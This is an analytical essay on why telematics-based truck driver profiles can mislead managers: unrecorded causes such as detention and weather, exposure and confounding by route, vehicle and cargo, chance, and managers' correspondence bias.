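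The conditions must also be unexpected. The definition, quoted in California Highway Patrol's *Hours of Service and Adverse Driving Conditions*, covers snow, ice, fog and other bad weather, and unusual road or traffic conditions. The driver must not have known of them, or reasonably been able to know, just before starting the day or setting off again after a qualifying rest. The same test applies to the firm just before it dispatches the driver. Ordinary rush-hour congestion does not count, according to J. J. Keller's *Adverse driving conditions exception to the 10 and 15 hour limits*. A slow warehouse would not seem to count either, however unexpected the wait, because the definition is about weather, roads and traffic.

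Whether a 12-hour driving day was legal can therefore depend on when a dispatcher last looked at the forecast, and no sensor in the truck records that time. J. J. Keller's *Adverse driving conditions exception to the 11 and 14 hour rules* advises drivers to note on the log that they used the exception and why. This is good advice, but software can take account of the note only if the firm exports it with the hours and a person or program reads it. A separate emergency rule lets drivers finish a run they could reasonably have completed without the emergency.

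A small group of American drivers, those specially trained to drive trucks built to service oil wells, must mark their waiting time at the well, either with an annotation or on a separate "waiting time" line. This time does not count toward their 14-hour day. Most other truckers have no such line. They log both an hour in a queue and an hour of loading as "on duty but not driving", and both hours count toward the 14.

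### Waiting at the loading dock

Truckers call it detention when a customer keeps them longer than loading or unloading takes. *Estimates Show Commercial Driver Detention Increases Crash Risks and Costs* (2018), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, explains why logs miss it. Contracts typically allow two hours at a site before the customer owes a fee, so firms and drivers tend to record only time beyond that. If a driver waits for an hour and then loads for an hour, probably nobody records the wait. Satellite data show when the truck arrived and left, but they do not separate queueing from loading.

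The auditors wanted to know whether long stops lead to crashes. No dataset covered both, so they linked two. The first recorded stops by trucks from 31 carriers, only two of them small, over seven months of 2013. The auditors used it to estimate how long trucks stay at customers' sites, given the carrier's size, type of operation and freight. They then predicted the average stay for each carrier in a federal crash database and related it to the carrier's monthly crashes, correcting for errors in the predictions.

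By one estimate, adding 15 minutes to the average stop raises the expected crash rate by 6.2%. In 2013, that would have meant 1.66 crashes per 100 trucks instead of 1.56, counting only crashes that involved a death, a significant injury or a towed vehicle. Drivers can rarely sleep while they wait, so a delay uses up their waking hours. Lost income may also tempt them to speed or break the rules on driving hours.

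FMCSA objected that the data were too limited for conclusions about crashes, and the auditors answered that their estimates were the best available. The objection has some force because the auditors predicted the waits from the type of firm, and a firm's size or freight may affect its crashes in other ways. The estimates also compare carriers, so they cannot show that any particular driver crashed or broke a rule because of a wait.

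There is even less direct evidence on infractions. In 2011 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that FMCSA examine how far detention contributes to hours-of-service violations. In 2015 FMCSA began a study that was meant to examine violations as well as crashes, using the opening and closing of trailer doors to distinguish loading from waiting. The agency cancelled the study when the technology supplier stopped supporting the work.

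Surveys supply some of the causes that logs leave out. The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry body, surveyed drivers and carriers for *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024). Among drivers hauling full loads in ordinary closed trailers, 52% had run out of on-duty hours at a customer's site because of detention, and 15.2% had done so more than ten times. Drivers also said that, on average, half of sites do not let them park while they wait. A driver whose hours run out at such a site may have to choose between blocking a gate and driving illegally. The figures rely on memory, and the industry has an interest in blaming its customers, but even at a much lower rate, many waits would lead to violations or near misses.

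Detention also varies with the freight. Drivers of refrigerated trailers reported it at 56.3% of stops, compared with 26.2% for flatbed drivers. Carriers reported it at 42.5% of stops for loads bought on the spot market and 33.8% for loads under contract. These differences support the second premise of the argument, that the missing causes fall unevenly, because a driver who always pulls a refrigerated trailer will keep facing more delays than a colleague with a flatbed.

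Women in the survey also reported more detention than drivers overall, at 49.1% of stops in 2023 compared with 39.3%, according to ATRI's *New Research Documents Substantial Financial and Safety Impacts from Truck Driver Detention* (2024). They reported more than men in every range of waiting time. Since 2014, the gap had narrowed from 13.2 percentage points to 5.4 for waits of over two hours, but had grown to 6.5 for shorter waits. The difference between women and men remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and experience, though only at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The published account does not mention an adjustment for type of freight, so part of the gap could come from the loads women carry and part from how sites treat them.

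ATRI also tested the common belief that drivers speed to make up for lost time. Researchers at North Carolina State University used satellite data from trucks visiting nine sites in May and October 2022, and counted a truck as detained if it stayed more than two hours. CDLLife's *Truckers detained at customer facilities drive 14.6% faster than non-detained drivers* reports that detained trucks drove 14.6% faster on average than the others.

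But they also drove faster before the stop, which catching up cannot explain because they had not yet lost any time there. Drivers might hurry because they know a site is slow, or the sites with long waits might lie on faster roads or receive trucks at quieter hours. With nine sites, it is hard to tell. The result gives managers a reason to look at the customer when a telematics system reports speeding near a delivery, but it does not prove that the customer caused the speeding.

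### Alerts from in-cab cameras

Cameras can show some of the missing causes, such as another car cutting in. But a driver's score can still mislead managers when software flags events and adds them to the score before anyone has watched the video.

In 2021, Amazon delivery drivers in the United States told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that cameras in their vans had marked them down for following too closely when another car cut in, and for distraction when they checked a mirror. These events lowered the scores their bonuses depended on. Amazon defended the cameras, saying accidents had fallen by almost half in a trial.

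The two complaints need different remedies. When the software mistakes a glance at a mirror for distraction, the alert is false, and better image recognition should make such errors rarer. The alert about following distance may be correct that the gap was too short, but it is unfair because the other motorist closed the gap. A sharper camera will still record that event, and only a rule or a reviewer that considers the preceding seconds can take it off the driver's score.

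Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a camera judges 1,000 glances in a day, five of them at a phone. It catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995. The driver gets about ten false alerts and five true ones, so two in three alerts are wrong even though the software judged 99% of glances correctly. A fleet choosing a camera should therefore ask what share of alerts reviewers overturn for each type of event, rather than rely on overall accuracy alone.

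By 2026 suppliers had built automated coaching on these events, so an unfair alert can now lead to a driver being coached on following distance because another car cut in. Samsara lets drivers review minor events themselves, which at least gives them a chance to spot the mistake.

### What repeated infractions can show

A safety manager is right to act when a driver takes 12 late breaks in a quarter, even though one late break proves little. A long run of infractions is unlikely to be bad luck alone, although a large fleet will always have a few clusters that arise by chance. A driver who often exceeds the driving-time limit is also often tired, whoever is responsible.

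The pattern shows that some cause persists, which could be careless habits, a tight schedule or a slow warehouse. In an invented fleet of 100 drivers, ten are careless and overrun a limit on 20% of their days. Another 20 are careful but deliver to a warehouse whose delays push them over the limit on 20% of their days. The remaining 70 overrun on 2% of their days. Over 20 working days, the manager can expect about four infractions from each driver in the first two groups and fewer than one from each of the rest.

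A list of repeat offenders will consist mostly of the first 30 drivers, and two-thirds of those are careful. Since both groups break the limit equally often, a record of infractions *R* does nothing to separate them:

P(careless | *R*) / P(warehouse | *R*) = (10 / 20) × 1 = 1/2

The 10 and the 20 are the sizes of the two groups, and the 1 means that a careless driver and a warehouse driver are equally likely to produce the record. A year of data would separate these 30 drivers from the other 70 almost perfectly, but the odds that one of the 30 is careless rather than a warehouse driver would still be one to two. To tell the two groups apart, the manager needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether the infractions stop when the driver changes customers, or whether colleagues on the same run have them too.

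Some drivers share the blame for a recurring delay. A driver who meets the same queue every Thursday could warn the dispatcher or, where the site allows it, use the wait as a proper break. If the driver does neither for months, a manager can fairly raise it. But the planner could also have learned from those delays. The 2020 European amendment describes exceptional circumstances as sudden, unavoidable and impossible to anticipate, and adds that drivers cannot invoke them systematically. As a delay becomes more regular, the driver has a weaker claim to an exception and the firm has a stronger duty under Article 10 to plan around it.

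The manager's next step also depends on its purpose. A manager can keep an exhausted driver off the road tonight without knowing why the driver is exhausted. Preventing the next infraction requires knowing the cause, because coaching won't help a driver who was held up in a queue, and a new schedule won't help one who habitually ignores the clock. Before taking away a bonus or giving a warning, the manager also has to know that the driver had a reasonable way to comply, which an infraction list doesn't show even if it has 12 entries.

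## Comparing drivers without route, vehicle or cargo

Drivers are hard to compare because they rarely do the same work. A driver on city deliveries meets more junctions, tighter delivery slots and fuller lay-bys than a colleague on the motorway. If a profile leaves out the route, vehicle and cargo, their effects appear to come from the driver, even when every log entry is correct.

### Exposure and confounding

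Before comparing drivers, a manager needs to know each driver's exposure, which is the amount of activity during which an event could happen, measured for example in shifts, driving hours or kilometres. A driver with six infractions in 200 shifts has more infractions than one with four in 50, but a lower rate (3 per 100 shifts against 8).

Counts that ignore exposure tend to pick out whoever works most. Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Damage Incidents, Fines, and Fuel Consumption from Truck Driver Data*, studied 180 drivers at a Dutch haulage firm over two years. The number of days a driver worked had a correlation of 0.45 with the number of damage incidents, higher than for any measure of how the driver drove. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.)

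The same thing happens with streets. La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues (2026), in *The Harsh Truth*, mapped 3.4 million episodes of harsh braking and acceleration in Milan. The main arteries stood out on the map of totals. When the researchers divided by exposure, defined as a street's traffic volume multiplied by its length, the map showed more localised hotspots.

The comparison also depends on whether events are counted per hour or per kilometre. If a city driver averaging 30 km/h and a motorway driver averaging 80 km/h each brake harshly once an hour, the city driver has 3.3 harsh brakes per 100 kilometres and the motorway driver has 1.25. Neither unit is wrong, but a manager who sees only the final score may not know which one the software supplier chose.

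Even a correct rate can mislead through confounding, a distortion in which a difference caused by one factor, such as the route, is credited to another, such as the driver. Route causes confounding when it affects the number of infractions and some drivers run the hard routes more often than others. A simple equation shows what goes into a driver's recorded rate:

*y* = μ + *D* + *R* + *V* + *C* + ε

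Here μ is the fleet's average rate, *D* is the driver's own effect, *R*, *V* and *C* are the average effects of the driver's routes, vehicles and cargoes, and ε is chance. A manager comparing two drivers wants the difference in *D*, but a profile built from the log alone gives the difference in *y*.

### Better on both routes but worse overall

Confounding can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, Driver A and a colleague, Driver B, each work 200 shifts.

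| | Motorway shifts | City shifts | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 1 infraction in 50 (2%) | 12 in 150 (8%) | 13 in 200 (6.5%) |
| Driver B | 6 infractions in 150 (4%) | 5 in 50 (10%) | 11 in 200 (5.5%) |

Driver A has a lower infraction rate than Driver B both on the motorway and in the city, but a higher rate overall. This is because Driver A spent three-quarters of the year in the city, where both drivers have more infractions, while Driver B spent three-quarters of it on the motorway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

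A fairer comparison gives both drivers the same mix of work. If each spent half their shifts on each kind of route, Driver A's rate would be (2% + 8%) / 2 = 5% and Driver B's would be (4% + 10%) / 2 = 7%. Driver A would have the lower rate under any mix, as long as it was the same for both drivers. A manager who works from the activity log sees only the last column of the table and may give the bonus to Driver B.

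### How much chance can do

Driver A's adjusted lead of two percentage points could also be due to chance. With so few infractions, chance alone typically moves the adjusted difference between two such drivers by about 2.7 points. The manager would be wrong to rank B first, but has little reason to rank A first either.

Chance matters even more over short periods. If every driver in a fleet has the same 5% risk of an infraction on each shift, the probability that a given driver has at least one in ten shifts is

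1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

About 40% of these identical drivers will therefore have at least one infraction on record, and about 8.6% will have two or more. In a fleet of 290, the number of drivers in the Granada data, about 25 will look like repeat offenders, and about three of those will have at least three infractions.

A manager who coaches those 25 drivers will probably be pleased with the result. Even if the coaching does nothing, the drivers will average half an infraction each over their next ten shifts, down from at least two, because their first record was partly due to bad luck of a kind that seldom recurs.

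Longer records reduce the role of chance, but slowly. To tell a driver with a 5% risk from one with a 7% risk, even roughly, a manager would need about 1,100 shifts from each, or around five years of work. If one had spent those years in the city and the other on the motorway, the extra data would only make the manager more confident in a comparison that was still unfair.

### What braking and fuel data show

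Some suppliers attribute harsh driving entirely to the driver. *Building the Next-Generation Driver Scorecard* (Mitchell, 2020), a trade article by a product strategist at the telematics firm MiX, describes harsh braking, acceleration and cornering as unnecessary for a driver who is properly aware of the road. It also lists weather and congestion data among the technical challenges that remain for a balanced scorecard.

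In the Dutch data, harsh braking seems to depend on the truck as well as the driver. The recording device counted any deceleration above 1.5 m/s² as a harsh brake, and drivers averaged about one an hour. Trucks with smaller engines had more harsh brakes, with a correlation of −0.57 across the fleet's 70 trucks and −0.40 across its drivers. Heavier trucks take longer to build up braking force, and their drivers may take more care to protect the load and stop the trailer from swinging.

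Driessen and colleagues also suggest that firms may give smaller trucks to less experienced or less skilled drivers, in which case engine size would partly reflect the driver. They could not test this because they had no data on the drivers' experience or the weight of their loads. The paper's recommendations favour smaller engines partly because they supposedly go with fewer harsh brakes, but the study found the opposite.

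The speeding measure was also flawed, because the device counted all driving above 84 km/h as speeding, whatever the local limit. It missed a driver doing 70 in a 50 zone but recorded one doing 85 on an empty motorway. Recorded speeding correlated with night work (0.54) and high average speed (0.61), but hardly at all with fines (0.06), although 77 of the 99 fines with a stated reason were for speeding. Drivers' rankings on this measure would therefore depend largely on the roads they used.

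The correlation between fuel use and engine size was 0.78 across trucks and 0.71 across drivers. The researchers concluded that the truck mattered more than the driver.

Drivers still made a difference, as harsh braking predicted fines even after the researchers adjusted for days worked, engine size, changes of vehicle, night work and average speed. The evidence on damage was weaker. Its link with harsh braking was no longer statistically significant once the researchers used ranks to limit the influence of a few extreme drivers, and only four of the 420 damage incidents were rear-end collisions, the kind that harsh braking might be expected to precede. Something else, such as work in crowded streets or a careless attitude, may cause both the braking and the damage.

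In the Milan study, after accounting for exposure, La Grotteria and colleagues found more harsh events on wider carriageways and near crossings and public transport stops, and fewer on streets with dense building frontage. Streets with painted cycle lanes had a harshness score 19.5% higher than similar streets with physically separated cycle paths. The data came from an insurer's vehicles, not a haulage fleet, and individual drivers were not followed, so the streets may also have differed in who used them. But a courier with a fixed round on streets where harsh events are more common would probably record more of them than a colleague elsewhere, and they would appear on a scorecard as the courier's own.

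Other researchers have tried to separate the driver from the conditions by holding one of them fixed:

- Gao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of driving behaviours of truck drivers using motorway tests*, studied truck drivers on the same two stretches of motorway. They argue that the way people drive has a significant effect on fuel economy, and that even highly experienced drivers waste fuel.
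- Svenson (2019), in *The Influence of Road Characteristics on Fuel Consumption for Logging Trucks*, did the opposite. One experienced driver took one logging truck around 300 kilometres of Swedish roads, chosen for their variety of slopes, bends and surfaces. Differences in fuel use between those roads cannot come from a change of driver or truck.

Such control is rarely possible in a working fleet, so researchers have to adjust the figures afterwards. *Does driving behavior matter?* (2015) did this for a Norwegian haulage company, using load weight, trailer type, route, engine power and several measures of driving. On narrow mountain roads, the road and the vehicle influenced fuel use more than the driver did, but driving behaviour still mattered.

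Managers can apply some of this without statistics. CVSE's *Electronic Score Cards Help Maintenance and Safety*, part of a course for carriers in British Columbia, advises them to compare drivers of the same truck, whose scores "should be very close". This accounts for the vehicle, but two drivers can take the same truck to different places with different loads. The course mentions neither route nor cargo before telling managers to find out where the driver can improve. A speaker quoted on the same page suggests a prize for the ten best scores in the company, which would again mean comparing drivers of different trucks.

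These studies measured braking, fuel and damage, but not breaches of the hours rules. For breaches, the best evidence of uneven conditions is still the difference in waiting times between types of freight.

### Correcting a score with expert opinion

A firm could try to correct a score for conditions that distort it. In *Contextual Intelligent Decisions*, Mafeni Mase, Pekaslan and colleagues (2022) propose doing this for British lorry drivers by asking people who know the trade. With the help of nine specialists, they chose 31 factors, including time pressure, rain and cameras in the cab. Then 93 people (20 lorry drivers, 24 fleet managers, 23 researchers and 26 road safety professionals) rated how each factor affects driving, from 1 (strong negative effect) through 5 (no effect) to 9 (strong positive effect). Anyone unsure could mark a range.

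The researchers used fuzzy sets to combine the answers. These sets record how much people's ranges agree at each point on the scale. The researchers then reduced each set to one number. High time pressure scored 2.45, low time pressure 7.55 and rain 3.78.

Their example has two drivers with identical risk scores of 83.09 out of 100, where a higher score is worse. The scores reflect harsh braking, speeding, heavy use of the throttle and over-revving. Both drivers were out in the rain, but one was under high time pressure and the other was not. Averaging the ratings for rain and time pressure gives 3.11 for the hurried driver and 5.67 for the unhurried one. The researchers turn this average, *x*, into a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5, which works out as

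*m* = 0.5 + (*x* − 1) / 8

The multipliers are 0.764 and 1.084, so the hurried driver's score falls to 63.48 and the unhurried driver's rises to 90.06.

The example shows how a correction could work, but it is not evidence that the corrected scores are accurate. The researchers simulated the original scores, and nobody checked the corrected ones against crashes. The researchers chose the range of multipliers by hand, after trying several, because it seemed the most appropriate. A range of 0.75 to 1.25 would have given the same two drivers about 73 and 87, halving the gap between them.

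The experts also disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), fleet managers and drivers scored below 0.5 on 27 of the 31 factors. For instance, most drivers thought rain made no difference, while the other groups thought it was harmful. Combining such answers into a single number may produce a compromise that few of the experts would accept.

The choice of factors is also a problem. The specialists dropped vehicle characteristics as irrelevant, although vehicle size mattered a good deal in the Dutch fleet. They kept "aggressive" and "distracted" as context. If raters considered aggression harmful, as seems likely, the formula would *lower* an aggressive driver's risk score. According to the paper, software can detect aggressive driving from telematics incidents, so a firm could end up discounting a driver's harsh braking because of that same harsh braking.

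In a second example from the paper, two energetic drivers both start at 75.24. The one with cameras in the cab ends at 83.59 and the one without at 76.97, because the experts thought cameras improve driving. The firm's choice to install cameras therefore gives one driver a worse score for the same record.

Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling*, do the opposite and lower the safety score in bad conditions. Their score also runs from 0 to 100, but higher is safer. The reductions include 40% for ice, 25% for darkness on an unlit road, 10% for driving between 10 pm and 5 am, and a further 5% when at least two bad conditions coincide. A raw score of 90 would drop to about 35 on an icy, unlit road at midnight, moving it from the "excellent" band to "high" risk.

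This is a reasonable warning about the trip, since ice is dangerous whoever is driving, but using it to judge the driver would penalise people for working winter nights. The paper lists eligibility for an insurance discount as one consequence of an excellent score. The evidence for the underlying model is also weak. The researchers created most of their "safe" examples by taking crash records and changing features such as darkness, bad weather and wet roads to safer values. A model trained on these examples will associate darkness and rain with crashes partly because the researchers built that contrast into the data.

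The correction by Mafeni Mase and colleagues has the reverse problem. A driver whom the firm has rushed may deserve less blame for speeding, but is no less likely to hit someone, so a lower *risk* score is misleading. A firm has to decide whether to measure how dangerous a trip was or how well the driver handled it, because one score cannot measure both.

### Using context to predict risk

Insurers mainly want to predict who will have accidents, and context can help with that. In *Judge Me in Context*, Moosavi and Ramnath (2023) used an insurer's data on car drivers in five American cities. They turned each trip into grids showing how often the car was at each combination of speed and acceleration. They measured how much each driver's grids differed from those of drivers with no accidents or citations in ten years. To add context, they made separate grids for urban roads and highways, and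 for day and night.

The software sorted 250 drivers whom it had not seen before into a low-risk and a high-risk group. Moosavi and Ramnath checked the groups against each driver's traffic citations and at-fault accidents over five years. One of their two models gave these results:

| Information used | Drivers in low-risk group | Average records, low-risk group | Average records, high-risk group |
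|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 43% | 0.526 | 0.764 |
| The same, plus road type and daylight | 25% | 0.297 | 0.874 |

Adding road type and daylight to the model widened the gap between the groups, though part of the improvement may come from a stricter definition of low risk, since the low-risk group shrank to about 60 people. Some kinds of context did not help. When the model used only speed and acceleration on bends, the two groups had almost identical records (0.659 and 0.662).

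A haulage firm should be careful about applying this result. Citations depend on where the police are and how much a person drives, and Moosavi and Ramnath did not divide the records by distance. They call these labels weak and regroup the drivers to reduce the problem. They also selected drivers who had one car and did not share it, so that each trip belonged to a known person. But when each driver uses only one car, nobody can separate the driver's effect from the car's. A manager deciding whom to discipline needs to separate them, though an insurer who covers both together has little need to.

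Newer methods try to make the scores more sensitive to circumstances. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) replaces fixed thresholds for risky driving with ones that adapt to each driver and change over time. In its tests, the distance to the vehicle ahead, weighted by speed, gave more stable and context-sensitive results than counts of harsh events. Adaptive thresholds could allow for a difficult route, but they could also hide a bad habit if someone who always follows too closely is judged against their own usual driving.

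Lee and Badescu (2026), in *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment*, measure how often a vehicle's acceleration is abnormal and how extreme it is compared with an insurer's whole portfolio. They update each driver's profile as trips accumulate and call the index "purely behavior-driven". That may be fair for the controlled dataset they tested it on, but in a working fleet a lorry's acceleration also depends on its load, the gradient and the traffic in front.

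### Would route details remove the bias?

Adding distance, vehicle and cargo to the profiles, as Vellido and colleagues propose, would help because a manager could compare Drivers A and B on each kind of route. The profiles could then fairly describe a driver who is good in towns but poor in the mountains, which no single ranking can do. The researchers expect these details to remove the bias, but they can do so only if they include everything important and if different drivers have done similar work.

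Runs with the same distance, vehicle and cargo can still differ in many other ways, such as whether they end at a warehouse that keeps drivers waiting. Dividing jobs into finer categories also leaves less data in each. Two bands of distance, two types of vehicle and two types of cargo make eight kinds of job, so a driver with ten shifts in a fortnight would have about one shift of each kind, which is too few to estimate an infraction rate.

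Drivers who always run the same route are harder to compare. Suppose Driver C drives only a mountain route, nobody else drives it, and C has infractions on 10% of shifts. The log then shows only the combined effect of the driver and the route. More years of the same work would not separate the two, but having someone else drive the route for a few months would begin to.

If drivers A and B both work the motorway, and B and C both work the mountain run, a manager can compare A with C through B, even if A and C never drive the same route. The Dutch fleet had many such links between vehicles, because drivers changed trucks about once every seven hours of driving and only six of the 180 never switched. But if two depots never share drivers or routes, a manager who ranks their drivers together has to assume that the work at both depots is equally hard.

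Qiu and Paga (2018), in *Adaptive Performance Assessment For Drivers Through Behavioral Advantage*, met this problem when they ranked 208 truck drivers by fuel economy at a machine-learning hackathon. They had records of 92,273 trips. A neural network learned what fuel economy to expect from the load, the vehicle and the terrain, and each driver's score was the average difference between the actual and expected figures:

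score = average of (*q* − *V*(*s*))

In this formula, *q* is the fuel economy on a trip and *V*(*s*) is the fuel economy the network predicts under conditions *s*. The method assumes that each driver has made enough trips to cover most conditions. The published ranking gives reason to doubt this, because the top two drivers show no variation between trips, as would happen if each had made only one.

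Qiu and Paga also regard overfitting, a model's tendency to memorise its training data, as an advantage here, but it is a serious drawback when only one driver covers a route. The network then learns what is normal for the route from that driver's own trips, so even an excellent driver looks normal. Adjusting for the route can therefore hide real differences between drivers as well as remove false ones.

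### When profiles decide who gets which route

Like the Granada group, Qiu and Paga want to use their results to assign work. They would give each trip to the driver whose usual behaviour is closest to the best behaviour their model predicts for that trip. Any policy that assigns work from such results affects the data used to build the next profile.

The effect can be large even when the drivers are identical. Suppose two drivers each have a 2% risk of an infraction on a motorway shift and an 8% risk on a city shift. They work ten mixed shifts each, and one of them happens to have an infraction. The firm moves that driver to city rounds and the other to the motorway. Over the next 200 shifts each, it can expect 16 infractions from the city driver and four from the motorway driver. The city driver now looks four times as bad in the profile, and the firm may well conclude that its first decision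 was right.

Adding the route to the profile now would hardly help. The two drivers have worked different routes since the decision, so managers can compare them on the same routes only for the first ten shifts. The firm lost the evidence that could have corrected the profile when it used the profile to assign routes.

The loop can also work against good drivers. A planner may give a trusted driver the awkward customers and the worst roads, which makes that driver's record worse. If the firm then acts on the record, it will take the hardest jobs away from the person who does them best.

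A firm can interrupt the loop by making some assignments without using the profile. It could rotate routes, or draw lots each month for a share of the runs among qualified drivers. Drawing lots will tend to even out differences between routes, including differences that nobody has recorded. However, a driver new to a route will be slower at first, and licences and home addresses limit who can do what. Even a few swaps would give the manager better evidence than years of fixed assignments. For driving behaviour, Driessen and colleagues suggest an easier improvement, using satellite positions to compare each driver with others on the same stretch of road.

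### Conditions that the driver chose

A firm can also adjust for too much. If a driver sets off half an hour late after a long breakfast and runs into the rush hour, adjusting for traffic will discount a delay that the driver caused. Adjusting fuel use for average speed creates the same problem. Speed depends partly on the road, but it is also one of the main things a driver controls, so a coach who wants to save fuel would want to keep it in the comparison.

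A sensible rule is to adjust for what the firm or the customer fixed before the shift, such as the route, vehicle, load and delivery slot, but not for what the driver decided on the road. The rule is hard to apply when the same condition can have different causes. Some drivers choose their own starting times, and owner-drivers may choose their loads. If a lorry is in heavy traffic at 8:15, the position data do not show whether the planner's decision or the driver's put it there.

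## How managers judge people from performance figures

A misleading profile does little harm if the manager corrects for what it leaves out. A manager who knows that Driver A spent most of the year in the city can allow for that when comparing A with Driver B. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this, though the people being judged were airport managers, students and game contestants, not drivers. In most of the tests, people made some allowance for circumstances, but not enough.

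### Correspondence bias

Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain what people do by their character or ability and to give their situation too little weight. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, explain it with an equation from the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

Behaviour = *f*(Disposition, Situation)

Disposition means a person's traits, abilities and inclinations. If its effect and the effect of the situation simply add up, an observer can work out the disposition by subtraction:

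Disposition = Behaviour − Situation

If a figure-skating judge always gives 0.2 points too many, subtracting 0.2 gives the score the skater deserved. People with correspondence bias subtract too little for the effect of the situation when they judge someone's behaviour. For a driver, the behaviour might be the recorded infraction rate, and the situation would include the route, vehicle, cargo and schedule.

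A manager who knows that Driver A's infraction rate is higher than Driver B's because of A's city work, but still thinks A is the worse driver, shows correspondence bias. Automation bias and prejudice can lead to the same conclusion. A manager with automation bias relies too heavily on a computer's output, and would accept the ranking because software produced it, even if the software had miscounted the infractions. A prejudiced manager would judge A more harshly because of, say, A's nationality, even if both drivers had identical records on identical routes. Correspondence bias can occur without a computer or hostility, and it favours whichever driver gets the easier work.

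Prejudice can affect how people explain success. *Ability or luck*, a systematic review from 2023, found that black people got less credit for their success than white people did. It found attribution errors in 10 of 14 results on race, but in only 9 of 24 on gender.

### The airport experiment

Early experiments on correspondence bias did not give observers the information they needed to correct for people's situations. In the best known, researchers randomly chose some participants to write quiz questions from their own knowledge and others to answer them. Observers thought the question-writers knew more, but they saw only one pair and had no way of knowing how an average contestant would have done.

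Swift and colleagues therefore gave people the figures they needed. They asked 129 professionals on executive courses, with an average of 18 years' work experience, to imagine running an airline and deciding which airport manager to promote. Each participant rated 12 candidates. For each candidate's airport, participants saw the percentage of flights that left on time in the five years before the candidate took over and in the five years since. Before the candidates took over, about 85% of flights left on time at half the airports and about 70% at the other half. Punctuality had since fallen by five percentage points, stayed the same or risen by five.

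The participants rated each candidate's performance from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good):

| Airport's past record | 5 points worse | No change | 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on time | 3.54 | 4.79 | 6.14 |
| 70% on time | 3.09 | 4.25 | 5.55 |

Candidates who had changed nothing scored 0.54 higher if they ran a punctual airport. The gap was the same when participants rated how much the candidates deserved promotion (4.30 against 3.76). Swift and colleagues conclude that the professionals rewarded candidates for good luck and punished them for bad luck.

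The professionals also allowed for most of the difference between airports. At the punctual airports, candidates whose own performance was ten points better were rated 2.60 higher (6.14 − 3.54), or 0.26 per point. If the professionals had looked only at the current on-time figures, the 15-point advantage of a punctual airport would have raised ratings by about 15 × 0.26 = 3.9. It raised them by 0.54, about 14% of that, so the professionals had discounted about 86% of the airport effect. They rated a candidate who had raised a late-running airport to 75% far higher than one who had let a punctual airport slip to 80%.

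The remaining 0.54 is equivalent to about two percentage points of a candidate's own performance. That could decide a promotion between two closely matched candidates but would rarely put a poor manager ahead of a good one.

Some of it may not be a mistake. An airport's past record reflects its previous managers as well as its runways and weather, so a manager who matches an able predecessor may deserve more credit than one who matches a weak predecessor. A route's usual infraction rate likewise depends partly on who has been driving it.

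### Grades and guesses

In another experiment, Swift and colleagues ruled out this explanation by assigning difficulty at random. They showed 156 people the results of six contestants who had guessed strangers' weights from photographs. A guess counted as correct only if it was within four pounds for three contestants chosen at random, and within 30 pounds for the other three. Participants knew all this and could see every guess next to the true weight, with correct answers in green and incorrect ones in red.

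They then picked three contestants to bet on in a new round, where each correct answer by their picks raised their chance of winning a $50 prize. Of the contestants they picked, 81% had been scored leniently. The green answers apparently swayed them more than the guesses did. The mistake reduced their chance of winning only slightly, as their picks averaged 3.56 correct answers out of ten, against 3.67 for the three most accurate contestants. They were also earning only 50 cents for a short survey, so they had little reason to do the arithmetic, and the researchers accept that more time and motivation might reduce the effect.

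Professionals did worse with grades than with airports. In a third experiment, 23 admissions staff at a selective university assessed nine fictional applicants from colleges that the instructions described as similar in quality. The average grade was 2.4 at the strictest colleges and 3.6 at the most lenient. Applicants who beat a strict college's average by 0.3 had a 26% chance of admission, while those who fell 0.3 short of a lenient college's average had a 30% chance. By the same kind of calculation as for the airports, the staff discounted only about half the effect of lenient grading. They did know that the college's average mattered, because when asked, they rated it about as important as the applicant's own grade.

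### Who collected the data, and did the result hold up?

Investigators later found data problems in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the four authors. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, co-author Don Moore states that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the 2013 paper's studies. The other two authors gave no information, and nobody answered the questions about access to the raw data or whether the data needed to reproduce the results still exist.

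In a message on the page, the authors add that, judging by their records, Gino neither collected nor analysed the data, and that they have no reason to doubt its authenticity. The message refers to the three studies in a 2010 paper by the same team, while the message on that paper's Many Co-Authors page refers to the four studies from 2013. The two messages seem to have been swapped, and together they cover both papers. This is reassuring, but it is the authors' own statement, not an independent check of the data.

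Better evidence comes from a different team. Scopelliti, Min and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, repeated the airport task online with 205 American adults. They estimated that the 15-point airport advantage raised ratings by about 1.02 on the seven-point scale, while ten points of the candidate's own performance raised them by about 2.17. These participants therefore failed to discount about 31% of the airport effect, compared with 14% for the executives. The online participants had less experience of promotion decisions, which may explain some of the difference.

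Scopelliti and colleagues also tested whether some people are more prone to the bias than others. In one example from their ten-question test, two salesmen flip a coin to decide who will tell new staff about strategies that work and who will tell them about strategies that fail. Test-takers then rate how confident they are that the man who described the successes sells more. Someone who scored one point above average on this test (which also runs from 1 to 7) would fail to correct for about half of the airport effect, and someone one point below average would fail to correct for about 18%. A driver's rating could therefore depend a good deal on which manager reads the figures.

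In a repeat with 109 business students, more biased students again gave less weight to performance adjusted for the airport. But on average, neither the raw nor the adjusted figures detectably affected the ratings. Students who were paying attention would probably not have ignored performance altogether, so this group gives no useful estimate of the average bias.

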